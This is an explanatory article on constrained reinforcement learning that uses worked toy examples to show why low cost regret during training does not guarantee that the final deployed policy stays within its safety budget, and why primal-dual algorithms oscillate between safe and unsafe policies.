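# Feasibility versus optimality in learned policies: why low cost regret does not guarantee a safe policy to deploy

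## What is a feasible policy, and what does regret measure?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep within limits, such as a cap on energy use or on the number of accidents. Theorists mostly grade algorithms for this problem by their regret, a running total of shortfalls in performance and excesses over the limits during training. Low regret means the agent did well over training as a whole, but it does not guarantee that the finished controller keeps within the limits, which is what the person installing it in a machine needs to know.

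### The setting

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a hospital. At each step it is in some *state*, which consists of its position, the people nearby, and its battery charge. It takes an *action*, such as turning left or waiting, and the action and chance together determine the next state. One shift of a fixed number of steps is an *episode*. The robot earns one point of *reward* for each parcel delivered and incurs one unit of *cost* for each collision. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The hospital sets a *budget*, the largest expected total cost that a policy may incur in an episode.

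The budget limits the expected number of collisions, so a budget of 0.2 requires a policy to average no more than one collision per five shifts over very many shifts. A policy that meets this requirement can still have several collisions in a single shift.

A problem of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP; the standard treatment is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ over an episode, $V_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost and $b$ for the budget. The task is then

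$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le b .$$

If there are several costs, each has its own budget, and the policy must stay within all of them. The agent does not initially know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, so it must estimate $V_r$ and $V_c$ from past episodes, which causes most of the difficulty.

### Passing a threshold and winning a comparison

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) defines a policy as *feasible* if its expected cost is at or below every budget. We can check this without looking at any other policy. The *optimal* policy is the feasible one with the highest expected reward, so whether a policy is optimal depends on which other policies are available. If the hospital opens a new lift, a policy that uses it may earn more reward than the previously optimal one. The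 older policy is still feasible because its expected number of collisions hasn't changed.

Because learners work from estimates, many theorems guarantee only approximate feasibility. A policy is *epsilon-feasible* if it exceeds no budget by more than a small number epsilon. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states the usual target, an epsilon-feasible policy whose reward is at most epsilon below the optimum. With a budget of 0.2 collisions and an epsilon of 0.05, an epsilon-feasible robot may cause up to a quarter more collisions than the hospital allowed.

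The room for error depends on the *Slater gap*, which is how far below the budget the safest available policy can keep its cost. For several costs, Zuo and Stradi define it as the largest slack that any single policy can keep under all the budgets at once. They distinguish it from the slack of the safe policy the learner knows at the start, which may be far smaller. If the gap is zero, every feasible policy has at least one cost exactly equal to its budget, so the slightest error in the wrong direction is a violation.

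### Why the best policy sits on the line

Suppose the hospital robot makes one choice per shift, whether to take the main hall or the service corridor. The hall gives an expected reward of 10 and 0.5 expected collisions, while the corridor gives 6 and 0.1. The budget is 0.2 collisions, so the Slater gap is 0.1. A policy is then a single number, the probability of taking the hall.

| Chance of taking the hall | Expected reward | Expected collisions | Feasible? |
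|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.24 | 6.96 | 0.196 | yes |
| 0.25 | 7 | 0.2 | yes, with nothing to spare |
| 0.26 | 7.04 | 0.204 | no |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | no |

The optimal policy takes the hall one time in four. It uses the whole budget, and it must randomise because a robot that always made the same choice could do no better than 6.

Neither feature is specific to these numbers. Suppose one policy's expected cost is below the budget, and another policy has a higher expected reward but exceeds the budget. If a heavily biased coin is tossed before each episode and the second policy is followed only on the rare heads, expected reward rises and expected cost can stay within the budget. The first policy was therefore not optimal. The exception is when the policy that maximises reward without the constraint already fits the budget, so the constraint has no effect. The robot can also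 randomise its actions during the shift instead of tossing a coin at the start. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that a policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state can reproduce the visiting frequencies of any policy, and therefore its expected reward and expected cost, which depend only on those frequencies. For episodes of fixed length, the state must include the step number.

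In an ordinary decision problem without constraints, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and one can find it by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, note that this procedure can fail when there are budgets, because the right action in one state depends on how much cost the policy expects to incur in all the others. They compute the optimum by linear programming instead. The optimal policy may then have to randomise, but only in a few states. For long-run average costs, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that it never needs to randomise in more states than there are constraints. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a matching result for discounted rewards, where later steps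 count for less: some optimal policy uses at most one extra action per constraint. With a single budget, a policy therefore needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state.

All of this assumes that the budget applies to an average. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) contrasts this with a stricter constraint that applies at every step and immediately rules out any action that could lead to a violation. Mixing such an action with a safe one then gains nothing, so a deterministic policy is good enough. Some engineers would welcome a deterministic policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concedes that randomised decisions are hard to justify on a website or in a self-driving car, where people want to know who or what was responsible for a decision. However, the same post shows that even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists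 is NP-hard. No efficient general method is known, and any such method could also be used to find round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. If randomisation is allowed and the same discount factor is used throughout, the check only requires solving a set of linear inequalities.

The post also has a two-state example in which the optimal policy depends on where episodes begin. The agent starts on the left with probability β and otherwise on the right. Moving from left to right earns reward but uses one unit of allowance, and starting on the right adds one unit back. When β is 0.6, the best policy stays on the left a third of the time. When β is 0.8, it must stay three quarters of the time, so the earlier policy is no longer feasible, because feasibility depends on the distribution of starting states as well as on the policy.

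When the optimal policy lies on the budget line, there are policies close to it on both sides of the line, so training can bring a policy close to the optimum and still leave it infeasible. For example, the robot that takes the hall with probability 0.26 is infeasible, although its reward is within 0.04 of optimal. The reward is slightly higher than optimal, as one should expect from a policy that exceeds the budget.

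### Regret

The idea of regret comes from statistics and game theory. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces it to Leonard Savage's 1951 review of a book by Abraham Wald on statistical decisions. Savage proposed measuring an action by the difference between what it yielded and what the best action would have yielded in the same circumstances. He called this difference "loss" and disliked the word "regret", which seems to have come from John Milnor. In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games and designed a randomised strategy whose average regret approaches zero over time. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010) traces sequential prediction to Herbert Robbins's work of 1950 and names David Blackwell and Hannan among the first to propose algorithms. Much later, Martin Zinkevich brought in convex optimisation, which *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025)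 describes as an important unifying step.

Online learning, the study of algorithms that alternate between predicting and updating, adopted regret because few other measures work when the data come from an arbitrary and possibly hostile source. There is no fixed distribution from which to draw a test set, and a raw score is uninformative because a hostile source can make every predictor do badly. Regret corrects for the difficulty of the sequence by comparing the predictor with the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Should Have Known Better* (Recht, 2026) gives the example of guessing which of two colours an opponent has in mind. A guesser looks hopeless compared with someone who knows the whole sequence, but if the colours are balanced, random guessing does as well as someone who knows the sequence and must name one colour throughout. Recht admits to finding this set-up confusing however often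 he explains it, and considers it most natural when the environment is random and stationary, so that one fixed choice is best.

That is close to the situation in a CMDP, where the fixed choice is the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Training produces a succession of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_K$, one per episode, and researchers call each of them an *iterate*. The *reward regret* after $K$ episodes is

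$$R_r(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi_k) \big).$$

The *cost regret* uses the budget as its yardstick:

$$R_c(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( V_c(\pi_k) - b \big).$$

A shift through the hall adds 0.3 to the robot's cost regret, and a shift by the service corridor takes away 0.1, so caution in one episode can pay for excess in another. The same happens with reward. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an unsafe policy can earn more than the optimal safe one, which makes its term negative; the hall contributes −3. Efroni and colleagues therefore distinguish these sums from stronger ones that keep only the positive terms. The *strong cost regret* is

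$$R_c^{+}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{0,\; V_c(\pi_k) - b\}.$$

With several costs, one reports the largest sum. A bound on the strong version also bounds the ordinary one, but the converse fails. Which version is appropriate depends on whether the harm can be offset. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, mention power grids, where each overload adds mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible damage. Staying within the limits afterwards does not repair the damage in either case. With a monthly spending limit, underspending on some days can offset overspending on others, so the ordinary sum may be appropriate.

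The usual theorem shows that regret is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, $K$. Suppose cost regret equals the square root of $K$. After 10,000 episodes it is 100, or 0.01 per episode. After a million it is 1,000, or 0.001 per episode. The total keeps rising, but the average falls towards zero. If an algorithm instead incurred regret of 0.01 in every episode, its total regret would be linear and its average would stay at 0.01.

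The phrase "of order square root of $K$" leaves out the multipliers in actual bounds. For one of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms, the bound on strong cost regret includes the square of the number of steps in an episode, along with factors for the size of the problem. For a 20-step episode, that square is 400. After 10,000 episodes, the bound is 400 × 100 = 40,000, or four collisions per episode, before including the other factors. True regret may be far lower, since the bound covers the worst case, but sublinear growth alone does not guarantee low regret after any particular number of episodes.

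### The run and the policy

Each of these sums runs over all the policies that training produced. In his foreword to Orabona's book, the computer scientist Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi states that the online measure assesses the learning algorithm as it runs on a sequence of data, not a fixed model produced by training. This is sensible for an agent that never stops learning and whose every episode takes place in the real world.

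Someone who receives only the last iterate, $\pi_K$, needs to know only $V_c(\pi_K)$, which has almost no effect on the total regret. Suppose the robot has trained for 10,000 shifts with a cost regret of 100, and its last policy always takes the main hall, causing 0.5 collisions a shift against a budget of 0.2. That policy contributes only 0.3 of the 100 and raises the average regret per shift by 0.00003. Strong cost regret is no more sensitive here, because the last policy is still one term among 10,000.

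A learner with high cost regret can still produce a feasible policy. A robot that goes through a simulated hall on all 10,000 shifts accumulates a cost regret of 3,000, the maximum in this example. If its designers use the data to work out each route's collision rate, and then give the hospital a policy that takes the hall one time in five, that policy is feasible, with 0.18 expected collisions per shift.

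## How can violations average out while no policy in hand is feasible?

Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, argue for guarantees about the final policy, because good averages over training do not make that policy feasible. The averages can mislead in four ways. Cautious episodes can cancel unsafe ones, every policy can lie slightly over the budget, unsafe policies can keep returning at longer and longer intervals, and the learner may be unable to tell which of its policies are feasible. All four can occur in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

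### One state and two actions

The problem has a single state, and each episode is a single decision. Acting fast gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and acting slowly gives zero for both. The budget is 1/2. A policy is one number, $p$, the probability of acting fast, and its expected reward and expected cost both equal $p$. Every policy with $p$ up to 1/2 is feasible, and $p = 1/2$ is optimal. The safest policy, $p = 0$, is 1/2 below the budget. This Slater gap is large, so none of the difficulties below come from a constraint that is hard to meet.

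An episode with policy $p$ adds $p - 1/2$ to the cost regret and $1/2 - p$ to the reward regret. The two totals are therefore equal and opposite, so an agent with a cost regret of 99 has earned 99 more in reward than the optimal policy would have.

### Cancellation

Let $p$ alternate between 1 and 0. Each fast episode adds 1/2 to the cost regret and each slow one subtracts 1/2, so both regrets are zero after every even number of episodes. Strong cost regret counts only the fast episodes and equals $K/4$, or 2,500 after 10,000 episodes. Müller and colleagues use this kind of alternation to show that an algorithm can have zero regret while being unsafe in every second episode.

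Half of these policies exceed the budget by 1/2, the largest excess possible here. The other half are feasible and earn nothing. Training ends with one or the other, depending on whether the number of episodes is odd or even. A mixture policy, which draws one of the stored policies at random for each episode, would act fast half the time and be optimal, but no single policy from training does this.

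A faster rate for the same sum still doesn't guarantee that any given policy is feasible. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that one of their algorithms keeps the total violation below a constant however long training runs. That is a much better rate than the square root of $K$, but this sum allows violations to cancel. The alternating agent would also satisfy a constant bound, because its total never rises above 1/2. Readers therefore need to check which sum a "bounded violation" theorem bounds.

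Safe and unsafe episodes don't have to be equally common, either. In *Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints*, Guo, Liu and colleagues give the example of one decision that is 1,000 units under the limit, followed by a thousand decisions that are each 1 unit over. The running total never rises above zero, although every decision except the first breaks the constraint. The excesses alone add up to 1,000. In the toy problem, one slow episode offsets the next 50 episodes at $p = 0.51$. An agent that repeated this cycle would be infeasible in 50 of every 51 episodes and would never have a positive cost regret.

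The violations can also come before the episodes that offset them. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives this case as its reason for using strong cost regret. An agent that acted fast for 5,000 episodes and slowly for the next 5,000 would finish with a cost regret of zero, having reached 2,500 halfway. The bounds that Efroni and colleagues prove for ordinary regret hold after every episode, so in a long enough training run they rule out acting fast for the whole first half. Shorter runs of fast episodes remain possible. If both regrets stay below $\sqrt{k}$ after every episode $k$, cost regret can still climb from about −98 to 100 shortly before episode 10,000, which allows almost 400 fast episodes in a row.

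Standard primal-dual algorithms, which alternate between improving the policy and adjusting a weight on cost, swing in roughly this way because the weight overshoots in both directions. Müller and colleagues ran one on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They gave the low-cost actions poor rewards, as in the toy problem, because the policy need not swing if it can earn a high reward without using up its budget. The standard algorithm kept breaking the constraint, yet it did better than their damped version on ordinary regret and worse only on strong regret.

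*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) reports similar behaviour on two more practical benchmarks, a quadrotor drone and a building. On the quadrotor, the comparison algorithms took about 10,000 episodes to settle, while the paper's method took fewer than 1,000. Even after settling, the weight that the comparison algorithms use to trade reward against cost swung about three times as widely. Their policies crossed the budget about four times as often on the quadrotor and nine times as often on the building.

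### Approach from outside

Now let the agent use $p = 1/2 + 1/(2\sqrt{k})$ in episode $k$. The value of $p$ falls from 1 in the first episode to 0.55 in episode 100 and 0.505 in episode 10,000. These policies converge to the optimum, but each one exceeds the budget.

The excess in episode $k$ is $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, and the excesses add up to slightly less than $\sqrt{K}$, or about 99 after 10,000 episodes. No episode is cautious enough to offset any of this excess, so strong cost regret equals ordinary cost regret, and both are sublinear. The mixture policy is also infeasible. It acts fast with probability 0.51, more often than the last policy does, because it still draws on the early policies.

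Whether the violation matters depends on the tolerance. The policies are epsilon-feasible from episode $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ onwards, which is episode 2,500 for an epsilon of 0.01 and episode 250,000 for 0.001. That may be good enough for a spending limit, but if the budget is a legal maximum, the agent never has a policy that complies.

Summing the squares of the excesses makes the history look better still, because squaring shrinks numbers between 0 and 1. Here the squares add up to only about 2.4 after 10,000 episodes. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) compares this measure with the plain sum of the excesses and shows that the plain sum is stricter.

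An agent can easily end up on this path, because many algorithms underestimate cost on purpose. An agent that assumed the worst about every unfamiliar action might never try it, and so never find out that the action was affordable. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, therefore subtract an allowance from the estimated cost of each action, and the allowance shrinks as the agent collects more data on that action. Suppose the toy agent subtracts $1/\sqrt{k}$ and so takes the cost of acting fast to be $1 - 1/\sqrt{k}$. It then acts fast as often as it believes it can afford to:

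$$p_k = \frac{1/2}{1 - 1/\sqrt{k}} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{k}} \quad \text{for large } k .$$

After 10,000 episodes, the agent estimates the cost at 0.99 and sets $p$ to 0.505, as in the history above. Random errors alone would sometimes leave it under the budget. But the designers make the allowance large enough to outweigh those errors, so with high probability the agent goes over the budget every time. More data reduces the excess but never removes it.

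Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming algorithms are also optimistic. One of them considers every CMDP consistent with the data and plans for the most favourable one. The advantage is that this planning problem always has a feasible solution, even early on when the estimates are poor. The algorithms also have bounds on strong cost regret that grow like the square root of $K$, but such a bound can hold even if no policy in the run is ever feasible.

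### Rare lapses

In the third history, the agent uses $p = 1$ when $k$ is a perfect square and $p = 1/2$ otherwise. The first 10,000 episodes include 100 perfect squares, and each adds 1/2 to the strong cost regret, for a total of 50. After $K$ episodes, the strong cost regret is about $\sqrt{K}/2$. Of the first 10,000 policies, 99% are optimal, and this share rises as training continues.

But the learner keeps producing unsafe policies, however long it trains. An engineer who stops training after 10,000 episodes gets $p = 1$, the worst possible policy, because 10,000 is a perfect square. The same happens after 100 episodes and after a million. If she had picked the stopping time at random from the 10,000 episodes, the risk of getting an unsafe policy would have been 1%. The regret bound alone doesn't guarantee a safe policy at a stopping time fixed in advance.

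The idea comes from *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017), which considers rewards without constraints. The paper gives the agent a regret allowance that grows without limit, and the agent makes a mistake whenever doing so keeps its regret within the allowance. If the allowance after $k$ episodes is $\sqrt{k}/2$ and each mistake adds 1/2 to the regret, the mistakes fall on the perfect squares. The construction works however slowly the allowance grows. An agent that lapses only when $k$ is a power of two never stops lapsing, but it does so only 14 times in the first 10,000 episodes, for a strong cost regret of 7.

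Dann and colleagues prove that some algorithms cannot avoid returning endlessly to a bad action, so this behaviour is not limited to contrived examples like the agent that misbehaves on perfect squares. Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines. Machine A pays out 55 per cent of the time. Machine B pays out 50 per cent of the time in one casino and 60 per cent in another, and the agent doesn't know which casino it is in. If there is some chance that it gives up on B for good after a limited number of tries in the first casino, the same results could also make it give up on B in the second, though less often. Giving up there would add 0.05 to its expected regret every round, so its expected regret would grow linearly. An agent whose expected regret is sublinear in both casinos must therefore keep trying B, even in the first casino, where B is the worse machine.

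Many algorithms keep retrying neglected actions because their allowance for uncertainty contains the logarithm of the number of episodes so far. While an action goes untried, the logarithm keeps growing but the data on that action do not, so the action eventually looks worth trying again. In a constrained problem, that action may exceed the budget.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues make the same criticism of regret in CMDPs in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024). Dann and colleagues add that regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. In their drug treatment example, rare severe complications and frequent minor side effects can add up to the same total. Likewise, the approach from outside and the rare lapses both have a strong cost regret of order $\sqrt{K}$, but the first agent is always slightly over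 the budget, while the second is usually exactly on it and occasionally at twice the permitted cost.

### Not knowing which policy is feasible

The agent with rare lapses has 9,900 optimal policies among its 10,000, but somebody has to recognise one to use it. This is easy in the toy problem, because $p$ is the expected cost. In a problem with many states, a policy's action probabilities do not show its cost, and the agent has only an estimate of it, as Efroni and colleagues note. In the model of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, the agent also sees the true cost of an action only with a random error added.

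The same difficulty arises in a variant of the toy problem. Suppose that acting fast costs either 0 or 2 with equal probability, which leaves expected costs unchanged. Suppose also that $p$ is hidden, and the only evidence about each policy is the cost of the one episode in which the agent used it. A natural precaution is to choose among the policies that incurred no cost. A policy with $p = 1/2$ incurs no cost three times in four, and a policy with $p = 1$ does so half the time. About 7,425 optimal policies and 50 unsafe ones would therefore remain. The precaution lowers the chance of picking an unsafe policy from 1 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

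Pooling the data from all episodes works much better, but it also has a limit. Suppose the agent again knows $p$ and estimates the cost of acting fast from 5,000 fast actions. The standard error of the average is about 0.014, so even if the estimate is exactly right, the agent can be confident only that the true cost is below about 1.03. It can therefore confirm that policies are feasible only up to about $p = 0.486$. The optimal policy is feasible, but the agent cannot establish this from any finite amount of noisy data, because the policy's cost exactly equals the budget.

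Early in training, the agent has no data to pool. Müller and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, it cannot identify an unsafe action without trying it at least once. They attribute this limitation to the CMDP model itself, so a better algorithm would not remove it.

### What would repair each history

The table gives the three histories after 10,000 episodes, with the original, noise-free costs.

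| | Cancellation | Approach from outside | Rare lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost regret | 0 | 99 | 50 |
| Strong cost regret | 2,500 | 99 | 50 |
| Is strong cost regret sublinear? | no | yes | yes |
| Infeasible policies | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Last policy | $p = 0$, feasible but earns nothing | $p = 0.505$, infeasible | $p = 1$, infeasible |
| Do the policies converge to the optimum? | no | yes | no |
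| Expected cost of the mixture policy | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.505 |

A sublinear bound on strong cost regret rules out the alternating agent, whose strong cost regret grows in proportion to $K$, but it doesn't rule out the other two histories. Zuo and colleagues compare six algorithms with bounds on strong regret. For the three whose strong cost regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, they list no guarantee that the last policy converges.

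Rare lapses call for a guarantee that the policies themselves converge. Dann and colleagues propose one called Uniform-PAC, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It requires that, with high probability and for every epsilon at once, the number of episodes with an error larger than epsilon stays below a polynomial in 1/epsilon. Lapses of size 1/2 must therefore eventually stop. Covering every epsilon matters because the older PAC guarantee, which fixes one epsilon in advance, allows an error of epsilon/2 in every episode. Many algorithms of that older type stop learning once they are within epsilon. Kitamura and colleagues prove a Uniform-PAC guarantee for a primal-dual algorithm in CMDPs, counting errors in reward and in cost.

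The agent that approaches from outside would satisfy even this definition. Its excess is larger than epsilon in fewer than $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, and it never earns less than the optimal policy. The agent needs a safety margin, an amount subtracted from the budget during learning. Liu, Li and Yang use one when they want a policy with no violation. If the toy agent aimed for 0.49 instead of 0.5, its policies would be feasible from episode 2,500 onwards, and in the long run it would give up 0.01 of reward per episode. This works only if the Slater gap is larger than the margin, since otherwise no policy can meet the lowered budget.

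An agent that doesn't know which policies are feasible can deliberately overestimate their costs and use only those whose estimates still fit the budget. At the start, these estimates may rule out every policy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues therefore assume that the agent begins with a policy whose cost is known to be strictly below the budget. The agent follows that policy until it has enough data to choose another.

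## Why do standard algorithms swing between safe and unsafe policies?

Most practical algorithms for constrained problems are primal-dual, which means they update a weight on cost along with the policy. Müller and colleagues explain that engineers prefer them because they need little computation and work with many kinds of policy, including large ones. They are still widely used as of 2026, and Lu and colleagues note that the final policy, which is normally the one people deploy, still tends to oscillate. The policy swings even when the algorithm knows every reward and cost exactly, because the weight depends on past policies and the next policy depends on the weight.

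### A price on cost

Suppose the agent pays λ points of reward for each unit of cost, with an allowance for the budget. Its score is then

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

This function is the *Lagrangian*, and λ is its *Lagrange multiplier*. Fixing λ removes the constraint and leaves an ordinary decision problem whose reward is the original reward minus λ times the cost. The agent can solve this problem by working backwards from the last step.

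For the hospital robot, the right penalty is 10 points per collision. The main hall then scores 10 − 10 × 0.5 = 5 points, and the service corridor 6 − 10 × 0.1 = 5. With a smaller penalty the hall scores higher, and with a larger one the corridor does. The right penalty also equals the reward the robot could gain per extra collision allowed. If the hospital allowed another 0.1 collisions per shift, the robot could take the hall an extra quarter of the time and earn one more point, which is again 10 points per collision.

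The Lagrangian turns the constrained problem into a game in which one player chooses the policy to maximize $L$ and the other chooses the multiplier λ to minimize it. If the policy exceeds the budget, the second player can lower $L$ without limit by raising λ. If the policy is feasible, the second player's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. A policy player who moves first should therefore choose the optimal feasible policy. Müller and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that in CMDPs the order of moves doesn't change the value of the game. So there is a multiplier λ* at which no policy, feasible or not, achieves an $L$ above $V_r(\pi^*)$.

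*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this Lagrange multiplier is at most the extra reward that the optimal policy earns over some safe policy, divided by how far that safe policy's cost is below the budget. For the robot, this bound is (7 − 6)/0.1 = 10, which is the multiplier's exact value. When the distance below the budget, called the Slater gap, is small, the multiplier can be very large. Algorithms use a bound of this kind to set a cap, $\lambda_{\max}$, on the multiplier.

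### The two updates

After each episode, the standard algorithm that Efroni and colleagues analysed makes two changes:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\, Q_k(s,a)\big),$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \text{the value in } [0,\lambda_{\max}] \text{ nearest to } \lambda_k + \eta\,\big(V_c(\pi_k) - b\big).$$

$\eta$ is the step size, and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. $Q_k(s,a)$ is the expected reward minus $\lambda_k$ times the expected cost over the rest of the episode, if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_k$. Actions with high $Q_k$ become more likely. $\lambda_k$ rises after a policy that exceeds the cost budget and falls after one that stays below it.

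In the toy problem, the budget is 1/2, and acting fast has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Acting fast is therefore worth 1 − λ, and the optimal multiplier λ is 1. Each episode multiplies the odds of acting fast, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{\eta(1-\lambda)}$ and adds $\eta(p - 1/2)$ to λ. The run in the table starts with even odds and λ = 0. Its step size, η = 1, is unrealistically large but keeps the cycle short.

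| Episode | Probability of acting fast, $p$ | Price, λ | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.23 | no |
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.05 | no |
| 7 | 0.93 | 1.97 | no |
| 9 | 0.56 | 2.73 | no |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.79 | yes |
| 12 | 0.01 | 2.01 | yes |
| 14 | 0.002 | 1.02 | yes |
| 17 | 0.008 | 0 | yes |
| 22 | 0.54 | 0 | no |

The penalty is almost right in episode 5, but by then the agent is acting fast 96 per cent of the time. The penalty keeps rising until $p$ falls below 1/2, when the penalty is nearly three times too high. It is almost right again in episode 14, when the agent hardly ever acts fast. The penalty then drops to zero and stays there until the agent next goes over the budget, in episode 22, and the cycle starts again.

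The overshoot happens because the price depends on the whole history of excesses rather than on the current policy. If the price starts at zero and stays between zero and the cap, it equals η times the cost regret so far. Once it is too high, only episodes below the budget can lower it, so the algorithm has to offset its unsafe episodes with cautious ones. In the first 21 episodes, the eight that exceed the budget add 2.8 to the strong cost regret, while the ordinary cost regret ends at −2.5.

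### The right price does not pick out a policy

One might hope to avoid the cycle by finding the right price first and then training a policy at that price. In the toy problem this fails completely. At λ = 1,

$$L(p, 1) = p - \big(p - \tfrac12\big) = \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every } p .$$

At the right price, every policy maximises the priced reward, including the optimal policy and $p = 1$, whose cost is twice the budget. In larger problems, not every policy ties at the right price, but infeasible ones can still tie with the optimal one. Kitamura and colleagues point out that maximising the priced reward at the right price can return a deterministic policy even in a CMDP where every feasible policy is stochastic.

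Replacing a constraint with a fixed penalty, such as a set number of points per collision, causes the same problem. In the toy problem, a penalty below 1 makes the agent act fast all the time, and a penalty above 1 makes it act slowly all the time. No fixed penalty makes $p = 1/2$ the only best policy. Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a fixed penalty is enough. They illustrate it with the two-state example described earlier, in which moving from left to right earns reward but uses up allowance. If three episodes in four start on the left and only the first step counts, the unique optimal policy stays on the left in two thirds of those episodes and earns 0.5 on average across all episodes. With a penalty below 1, the best policy always moves, which earns 1 but exceeds the limit by 0.5, while with a penalty above 1 it never moves and earns 0.25.

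*ReLOAD* (2023) reports a version of this failure in experiments. Optimising the reward with the Lagrange multiplier fixed at its optimal value performed worse than an algorithm whose policy and multiplier converge together.

An algorithm can keep its Lagrange multiplier λ very close to the right value and still have unstable policies. *Dual* algorithms compute the best policy in full at each λ before they change λ. In the toy problem with a step size of 0.1, λ climbs from zero by 0.05 per episode, reaches 1 after 20 episodes, and then stays within 0.05 of it. Meanwhile the policy flips between $p = 1$ and $p = 0$, like the alternating agent whose violations cancelled. Lu and colleagues trace the difficulty to ties between policies, which can give the best attainable score, as a function of λ, a corner where its slope is undefined. Here the score is V-shaped, equal to 1 − λ/2 when λ is below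 1 and λ/2 when it is above. Each update to λ is proportional to the slope, which is −1/2 on one side of the corner and +1/2 on the other, so the steps never get smaller near the bottom.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also give an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards induces the optimal policy. They conclude that neither fixed penalties nor classical primal-dual methods can solve every constrained problem. They instead add the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the constraint) to the state, so that the agent learns what to do at each value, and keep updating it while the agent operates. They prove that this system samples its actions from the optimal policy. The user must therefore deploy the multiplier update along with the policy. In the toy problem, such an agent could act fast whenever the multiplier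 was below 1 and slowly whenever it was above, which would keep to the budget over many episodes but not in each one.

### How a cycle produces good averages

With smaller steps, the toy algorithm still cycles. To see why, measure the distance of the policy and price from the solution by

$$D = (\lambda - 1)^2 - \ln\big(4p(1-p)\big),$$

which is zero only at $p = 1/2$ and λ = 1. To first order in η, the price update changes $D$ by $2\eta(\lambda - 1)(p - 1/2)$, and the policy update changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. The two cancel. What is left is positive and of order $\eta^2$, so the pair drifts slowly outwards until the floor on the price brings it back.

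$D$ equals 1 at the start, when the odds are even and the price is zero. If it stays close to 1, $p$ must swing between about 0.10 and 0.90 while the price swings between 0 and 2. The step size η does not appear in $D$, so it hardly affects the size of the swing when the steps are small. It does affect the speed, since one cycle takes about 14/η episodes.

This holds only if both updates use the same step size. Reducing only the Lagrange multiplier's step size widens the swings, because the policy can reach an extreme before the multiplier adjusts. Older convergence proofs rely on updating the policy and the multiplier at very different speeds. Ding and colleagues object that these methods are hard to tune, and that a guarantee about the limit does not bound the overshoot in a finite run.

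Yet the averages come out well, because each player has low regret in the game. With a step size of order $1/\sqrt{K}$, each player does almost as well over $K$ episodes as the best fixed choice would have done against the same opponent. Let $E_K$, which is of order $\sqrt{K}$, bound the sum of the two players' regrets. Then for any fixed price λ up to the cap,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( L(\pi^*, \lambda_k) - L(\pi_k, \lambda) \big) \le E_K .$$

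Since π* is feasible, $L(\pi^*, \lambda_k)$ is at least $V_r(\pi^*)$. Substituting this gives a bound on the two regrets together:

$$R_r(K) + \lambda\, R_c(K) \le E_K .$$

Setting λ to zero bounds the reward regret. For the cost regret, recall that no policy scores more than $V_r(\pi^*)$ at the price λ*. This means that $R_r(K) \ge -\lambda^* R_c(K)$, and setting λ to the cap then gives

$$R_c(K) \le \frac{E_K}{\lambda_{\max} - \lambda^*} .$$

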